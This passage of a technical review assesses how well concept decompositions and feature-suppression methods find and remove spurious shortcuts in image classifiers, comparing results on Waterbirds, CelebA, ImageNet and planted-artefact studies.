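The odds of answering "blond" rose by the same factor for all three. Adding a constant to the "blond" score, which uses no information about gender, would produce roughly this pattern. The concepts that the method flagged also fit this explanation. Five of the six published examples belong to the class "not blond", and one of them shows only dark hair, so subtracting them removes evidence against "blond". The figures are averages over ten networks and cannot prove that this is what happened. To test it, one could add a constant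 to the untreated network's "blond" score until it makes as many mistakes as the treated network on people who are not blond, then compare the two networks' results for blond men.

On Colored MNIST, suppression did not help under any audit set, even though this dataset has the clearest match between concepts and the spurious attribute. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape share directions at the chosen rank, so removing one damages the other. This is plausible because a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the colour direction has 64% of its squared length orthogonal to colour, and subtracting the direction removes that part too.

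Worst-group accuracy is also a harsh measure here, because it is the lowest accuracy among a hundred groups. The method usually left about half or more of the colour shortcuts in place, and it always left the one between grey and the digit 9. The network would still classify other digits on a grey background as 9s, and one such group is enough to keep the score low. Removing the flagged concepts did less damage than removing random ones under all three audit sets, so the ranking still contains some information.

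In the unbiased networks, suppressing directions that were falsely flagged lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points with one audit set and 13 with the other. The 13-point loss was larger than the loss from random removal, although it varied a lot between runs. An auditor should therefore test suppression on labelled images before using it in a deployed network.

### Comparison with retraining

Suppression doesn't change the network's weights. Most other methods retrain part or all of the network and reach much higher worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues compare their results with three of them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network with extra emphasis on the images the first one got wrong. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the encoder and retrains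 the last layer on balanced groups.

Two methods need fewer attribute labels than Group DRO or DFR. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses none. It clusters the training images of each class by their CLIP activations and fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures of each cluster. It then trains a classifier on the real images plus generated ones, mostly from rare clusters, and retrains its last layer on a balanced generated set. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder frozen. It takes the validation images with the highest loss in each class and adjusts a small set of training activations until a last layer trained on them does well on those images. It uses attribute labels only to choose between models.

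The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Where there is an arrow, the first number is for the untreated network.

| Method | Retrained part | Use of attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | None | None | 45.9 → 63.8 | 43.4 → 53.8 |
| MaskTune | Whole network | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| SAGE | Whole network | None | 73.2 → 89.5 | 44.6 → 85.7 |
| JTT | Whole network | Model selection | 86.7 | 81.1 |
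| HSFM | Last layer | Model selection | 74.6 → 93.1 | 30.6 → 89.2 |
| Group DRO | Whole network | Training and model selection | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Last layer | Retraining the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |

(MaskTune, whose results come from the comparison by Luo and colleagues, hides the image regions that influenced a network most and trains it further on what is left.)

The rows are not strictly comparable. Vitry and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, while the others used a ResNet-50. Vitry and colleagues' CelebA training set also had a stronger correlation than the standard one. The untreated ResNet-50 in the SAGE experiments reached 73.2% on Waterbirds, almost ten points more than the ResNet-18 after suppression. Part of the 17.9-point gain was possible only because the ResNet-18 started so low.

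Some of the competing results also depend on labels that an auditor would not have. Luo and colleagues list JTT at 40.6% on CelebA when its settings are chosen without attribute labels, and at 81.1% when they are chosen with them. Suppression reaches 53.8%, which is better than JTT without those labels. It also lowers average accuracy on CelebA by 0.4 points, compared with 5.4 for SAGE and about 5 for HSFM.

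HSFM is perhaps the most informative comparison, because it uses much the same material as the gradient score, a frozen encoder and the network's failures on held-out images. The main difference is that HSFM changes the weights of the last layer. In the running example, suppressing water did not help with the waterbird on land. A retrained head could instead use the rule a₁ − 1, which depends only on the neuron that responds to birds and not to water. This rule correctly classifies the waterbird on land, the landbird on water and the waterbird on water without editing the activations. In the SAGE experiments, retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on generated images also helped, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 85.9%. The full method reached 89.5%.

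An auditor who already knows that backgrounds are the problem can also retrain the encoder. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting activations, which largely cancels the backgrounds. They then train the encoder to produce this average on any background. With a CLIP encoder and a new last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.1% at the usual correlation and 91.8% when every training bird had its typical background. An encoder trained on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels reached 82.7% and 71.4%. The method needs outlines of the objects, and they say it would not work on CelebA, where the spurious attribute is part of the face.

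They also report results for RoboShot and DIAL, which, like suppression, edit a model's activations without retraining it. On CLIP, with no training on Waterbirds, these methods raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 58.0% and 59.7%, respectively. Suppression started lower and gained more, so it compares well with them, although the underlying models are very different.

### What a gain proves about a direction

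Suppression is an intervention, so unlike alignment scores it provides evidence about what the head uses. If removing a direction changes the predictions, the head was responding to something the method removed. On Waterbirds, the comparison with random concepts and the improvement in both classes make it likely that the head was responding at least partly to the background.

A gain in accuracy is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Removing the mixed direction (1, 3, 4) changed the ratio of bird to water from 1:1 to 3:1, which could easily improve accuracy on landbirds in front of water. An auditor who concluded from this gain that the direction means "water" would be wrong. On CelebA, suppressing even a direction for dark hair, which is part of the class definition, could raise worst-group accuracy by making the network answer "blond" more often. Vitry and colleagues nonetheless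 cite the gain as a sign that their dark-hair concept encodes bias.

They also removed all flagged concepts at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any single concept. Removing one concept at a time would show which ones matter. On Waterbirds, one could also paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds, then check whether removing a concept shrinks the difference between the network's scores for the two images. If it does, and the scores still separate waterbirds from landbirds as well as before, the concept carries background information that the network uses and little that it needs to recognise the bird.

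A lack of gain from suppressing a direction is even weaker evidence about whether it represents a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts correlated with colour and the networks relied on colour, yet worst-group accuracy fell when Vitry and colleagues removed those concepts. Removing a direction that represents a shortcut can still be a poor choice, either because the direction also carries information about the digit or because other shortcuts remain.

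## Evidence from other decompositions, human studies and planted artefacts

The experiments on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA compare concept directions with already labelled attributes. They leave open whether a person looking at the concepts would notice the shortcut, and whether decompositions can find shortcuts nobody suspected. Other studies address these questions, mostly with decompositions other than NMF. Their results conflict, partly because the studies used very different cues.

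### People predicting a biased classifier

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's output helped people predict a model's answers. In the benchmark they used, participants study a small set of images with the model's predictions and an explanation, try to work out the model's rule, and then predict its answers on new images. They do this over three sessions. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations.

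One of the three tasks is to find a bias. The model has to tell huskies from wolves. The images come from the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, in which a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly.

| Explanation | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 1.00 |
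| ACE | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 1.15 |
| Grad-CAM (best of six heatmap methods) | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 1.34 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 82.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 1.38 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 90.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 1.53 |

People with the full version of CRAFT averaged 94%, compared with 62% for people without explanations, so most of them had probably found the rule. Concept images alone brought the average to 85%, only slightly above the 82% for Grad-CAM. Much of CRAFT's advantage over Grad-CAM therefore came from seeing both what a concept looks like and where it appears. The test doesn't show that any single direction represented snow, because people could have inferred the rule from several concepts that each contained some snow.

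In the second task, the model classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. CRAFT again helped, but its utility of 1.15 was close to the 1.13 of the best heatmaps.

CRAFT did not help people with the third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes. People with CRAFT scored 56.5%, 50.6% and 49.4%, while people without explanations scored 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8%. No other method beat the people without explanations either. Fel and colleagues chose this task as an example of complex model errors, so it does not test whether people can find a background shortcut. But it shows that people can study a model's concepts and still predict the model no better than by guessing.

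People may also find a concept coherent without learning anything useful about the model from it. Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts five image crops and asked them to pick the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts were right 70% of the time for ordinary concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts from CRAFT's recursion. Non-experts were right 61% and 67% of the time, and the improvement was statistically significant only for them.

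*Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on concepts from a singular value decomposition, in which 30 participants found the odd one out 88% of the time. The researchers also used the concepts to flag unusual images. The network was only slightly less accurate on the flagged validation images (73%) than on the rest (78%). Some flagged images were drawings or very blurry, and others contained several objects, any of which could have been the labelled one. The study had no known spurious attribute, so it cannot show whether any concept tracked one.

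### Class-wise PCA on ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features that nobody had labelled. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the network head's weight for that class, then applied PCA to the results for the class's training images. The class score is then exactly a constant plus one contribution from each component, so the decomposition gives each component's effect on the score, which NMF does not.

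The network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. With such a robust network, one can check a component by adjusting the pixels of a plain grey image to increase the component's contribution. The result often shows recognisable objects, whereas an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

Neuhaus and colleagues generated an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance in a class. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each one, a machine-learning researcher looked at the generated image, the five training images in which the component was strongest, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently contained the same thing, and the heatmaps lay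 mostly off the class object.

The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. That is only about 3% of the 10,000 components inspected, but 13 hours is a short time for screening all of ImageNet.

One of the components for "hummingbird" represents bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. PCA is well suited to a cue of this frequency because, by the earlier formula f(1 − f), a cue in 15% of images has a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for one in 95%. The result is so far weaker evidence that PCA would find the water behind nearly every waterbird.

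The method also did better than examining single neurons. An earlier search of ImageNet examined the five most important neurons for each class. In the network used for that search, the top neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar images and missed the feeder, while the top PCA components picked out different groups of images.

### Images with the cue but not the object

To check their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain the spurious feature without the class object. They ranked the nine million OpenImages pictures by how much of a component each contained. Four classifiers, including three ordinary ones, labelled pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds and pictures of graffiti as freight cars. The classifiers also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

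Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this kind of error. Graffiti on a wall belongs to no ImageNet class, so a test set of ImageNet classes may contain no pictures of it. The gradient score of Vitry and colleagues would have the same problem, because it requires mistakes on images with class labels.

Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign it to the class. A model's score for a feature is the probability that it rates a random test image of the class above a random photograph of the feature alone. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The table gives average scores over the 100 features before and after SpuFix, a correction that removes every positive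 contribution of a spurious component from the class score.

| Classifier | Training images | Original score | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |

All of these networks relied on the features to some extent, but those first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k relied on them less. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the features, such as bird feeders. We cannot tell from the low scores how often a feeder alone makes a classifier answer "hummingbird", because the dataset includes only photographs that at least two classifiers had already misclassified.

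SpuFix lowered the robust network's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. Its gain cannot come from lowering the class score by the same amount for every image, since that would leave the ranking of images unchanged. However, the photographs were selected because they contained a lot of the component that SpuFix removes, so some improvement on the robust network was almost guaranteed. On the ordinary ImageNet classifiers in the comparison, where SpuFix needed a matching direction in each network, the gain was between 0.002 and 0.025.

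The PCA study is good evidence that people can find real, unsuspected shortcuts by inspecting directions. It cannot show how many they missed, because no complete list of ImageNet's shortcuts exists.

### Sparse autoencoders and bias in a dataset

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the cues associated with each class in a dataset. They trained it on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, then applied the same features to other datasets.

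For each class, they separate features of the object from features of its context. They hide the part of the image where a feature is active, or everything except that part, and measure how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name. If the feature has little effect on the match, they count it as context. They call a context feature a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context features. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so "beach" is a bias for that class.

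Choi and Lim tested this on datasets with known biases by retrieving the ten images in which a bias feature was strongest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all ten showed the correct attribute, but two earlier methods also scored 100%. On NICO++, which has photographs of objects in different settings, 73–74% of the retrieved images showed the correct attribute, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. Ten top images are a narrow basis for judging a feature, for the reasons given in the discussion of background share.

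In a broader test, Choi and Lim chose the feature that best predicted each attribute on labelled training images, then measured its F1 score on all the test images. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The average was 0.78 for backgrounds in Waterbirds and 0.81 for facial attributes in CelebA. CLIP's activations therefore contain fairly good single directions for these attributes, but an auditor without labels would still have to pick them out of a very large dictionary.

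On ImageNet and other ordinary datasets, the method found an average of 2.45 bias features per class, including necklaces on mannequins and New York City in pictures of ice rinks. The autoencoder does not use the activations of the classifier being audited, so these findings describe the images, and the classifier may not rely on the cues.

Choi and Lim provide some indirect evidence that classifiers use such cues. They divided test images by whether the object features and the bias features were stronger than average for the class. Across 34 ImageNet models, accuracy was highest when both were strong and somewhat lower when only the object features were strong. The missing cue may explain the difference, but images with unusual backgrounds could also be harder for other reasons.

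### Switching off features chosen with labels

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features affect the predictions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. For every layer, they used attribute labels to find the features that were more active on average in images with the spurious attribute than in images without it. They then set those features to zero.

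The Waterbirds task was the usual one. On CelebA they swapped the attributes' roles, so the model had to identify gender and blond hair was the spurious cue. They chose how many features to switch off in two ways. The strict setting aimed for high overall and worst-group accuracy, and the relaxed setting allowed other groups to lose up to four percentage points of accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy at the best layer, in percent.

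| Task | Original | Strict | Relaxed | Random features, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 77.2–78.9 |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 22.1–22.6 |

The strict gains are small. They amount to six more men and 14 more birds classified correctly, if the worst groups are the 180 blond men and the 642 waterbirds on land in the standard test sets, which fits the percentages exactly. They are also the best results from up to twelve layers and several autoencoders, so chance may have contributed. The relaxed gains are more convincing, since switching off random features changed almost nothing. Switching off individual neurons chosen in the same way did not help on Waterbirds.

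The best layer for Waterbirds was earlier than the best layer for CelebA in both settings. Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread cues such as backgrounds are easier to separate before the network mixes them with other features. If so, that is a reason to try NMF at earlier layers too.

They had much better results against an attack in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. To find the relevant features, they compared the same images with and without added text, then switched off 495 of the 49,152 features. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. This is close to an ideal case for finding a cue's features, because the text is visible, confined to one place, and the only difference between the paired images.

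These experiments show that a cue can have features that affect the predictions, but not that an auditor could find those features without labels.

### Concepts the model uses but rarely sees with the class

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to identify spurious concepts automatically. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use features from one layer to predict what later layers compute. The trained weights indicate how strongly a feature in one layer can influence a feature in another.

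For a given class, they pick the late feature that most influences the class score and look at the earlier features that feed into it. They compare each earlier feature's influence with how often it is active with the late feature in pictures of the class. They call an influential earlier feature spurious if the two are rarely active together and causal if they often are.

They report this for two classes, finding graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", as Neuhaus and colleagues did. Two classes are too few to estimate how often the method succeeds, particularly since both associations were already in the literature.

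The rule could also fail on a stronger shortcut. It would classify water as causal if applied to the Waterbirds training images, because water is both influential and common there. Chen and colleagues recognise that the images should come from a less biased source, so they combine three datasets. An auditor who doesn't know the bias cannot easily check whether a new source is free of it.

Their second experiment removes background information from a bird classifier built on CLIP. They collect the features that matter in images with water backgrounds and those that matter in images with land backgrounds. Features that appear in both sets should represent the bird, so they keep these and replace all the others with their average values. This procedure uses background labels.

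| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

A general shift towards the answer "waterbird" could explain the rise from 0.48 to 0.71. The odds of that answer rose by a factor of about 2.6 for both kinds of bird, although rounding makes the figure for landbirds very rough. Removing random features caused a large shift in the opposite direction, so removal alone can change the balance between the classes. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy for landbirds on water, the group whose accuracy such a shift would lower most.

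### Planted tags, stripes and blur

When researchers plant an artefact, they know what an explanation should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added one of three artefacts to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

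To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and normal if, for every artefact, fewer than 10% did.

Adebayo and colleagues used the concept method of Kim and colleagues, which measures how sensitive a class score is to directions learned from labelled examples. When given examples of the artefact, the method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also correctly indicated that the normal models did not rely on the artefacts. Without such examples, Adebayo and colleagues could only compare the scores of ordinary medical concepts in spurious and normal models, and they found no significant difference for any artefact.

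Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. For the spurious model, the median rating with the concept method was 3 without the warning and 2 with it. Without any explanation, the median was 4 in both cases. They conclude that only people who had both the warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model.

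The warning may simply have made people stricter about both models. With the concept method, the normal model's median rating also fell by one point, from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning.

These results only partly apply to NMF. Because NMF needs no labelled examples, it could return a direction for a tag that nobody suspected. However, some of the audit images must contain that tag, because NMF only describes patterns in the patches it receives.

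The failure on blur is more worrying for NMF, because it occurred even with labelled examples. Blur, like the scanner's colour shift discussed earlier, never appears in a patch by itself. People looking at the top patches might also mistake the blur for ordinary camera focus.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain information about a spurious cue that people fail to notice. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from unseen networks, so 0.5 means it found no useful information.

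Cardozo and colleagues compared heatmaps, lists of influential training examples, and Concept Model Extraction (CME), a concept method that predicts concept labels from a network's activations. The networks recognised shapes in two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted artefacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

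| Images | Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Cardozo and colleagues say that concept extraction consistently did worst. It was worst in five of the six cases, but scored slightly higher than heatmaps for noise on dSprites. All its scores were above 0.5, so the explanations contained some information.

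Part of the deficit is inherent in concept explanations. In a simpler test, Cardozo and colleagues simulated a perfect concept method that reports the shape and whether the network detects the artefact. It scored only 0.75, because its explanations are the same for both kinds of network when the image contains no artefact. Heatmaps and example lists also give the classifier more to use, because they contain far more numbers than a short list of concepts.

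The test is also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that artefact was already known. No auditor has such a collection. The scores therefore measure how much information an explanation contains, but a person seeing it for the first time may recognise very little of it. NMF directions are a different kind of explanation from CME, so they might score higher or lower.

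### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count success. Neuhaus and colleagues report the shortcuts they found, but nobody knows how many they missed. Adebayo and colleagues planted each artefact, so every miss is known and counts against the method. A method could look good in the first kind of study and poor in the second even if it performed equally well in both.

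The effect of visibility is the clearest, because Adebayo and colleagues varied the artefact while keeping the method the same. Labelled directions revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The successes on ImageNet also involve things people can see and name, such as feeders and graffiti. This may partly reflect the selection procedure, which required a recognisable object in the generated image and would have excluded a blur or a slight change of colour.

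The evidence on whether a cue must be local is weaker. Snow and forest cover large areas, but patches can show them without the animal, whereas noise over the whole image never appears alone. The planted artefacts do not support a simple rule, however, because CME scored best on noise in dSprites and worst on noise in 3dshapes. The weak match between NMF concepts and "Male" on CelebA is consistent with diffuse cues being harder to capture, but that experiment did not vary the cue either.

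With Kim and colleagues' method, people must know the cue in advance to produce a direction. With PCA or NMF, the direction already exists, and people need to know the cue only to recognise it. Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewers recognised such directions without knowing the cue in advance, but they knew to look for an object that does not belong to the class, and they always saw images in which the component was strong. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, and those without the warning had no particular reason to look for a shortcut.

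### NMF and other methods on the same biased model

Among these studies, only the husky and wolf experiment compares NMF with another decomposition on the same biased model. People who saw only CRAFT's concepts predicted the model's outputs with 85% accuracy, compared with 71% for ACE, which uses k-means. CRAFT and ACE also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the concepts, so the advantage may not come from NMF itself. The experiment did not measure how well either method's directions matched snow.

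The other comparisons leave out NMF. Neuhaus and colleagues compared PCA with single neurons, and Chen and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders. The Waterbirds results for autoencoders and transcoders cannot be ranked against those for NMF either. The NMF suppression experiment used a ResNet-18 and selected concepts without attribute labels, whereas the autoencoder and transcoder studies used CLIP and selected features with labels. CLIP also started at 22% in one of those studies and 48% in the other. A fair comparison would apply every method to the same biased network and audit images, and let people inspect the same number of directions from each.
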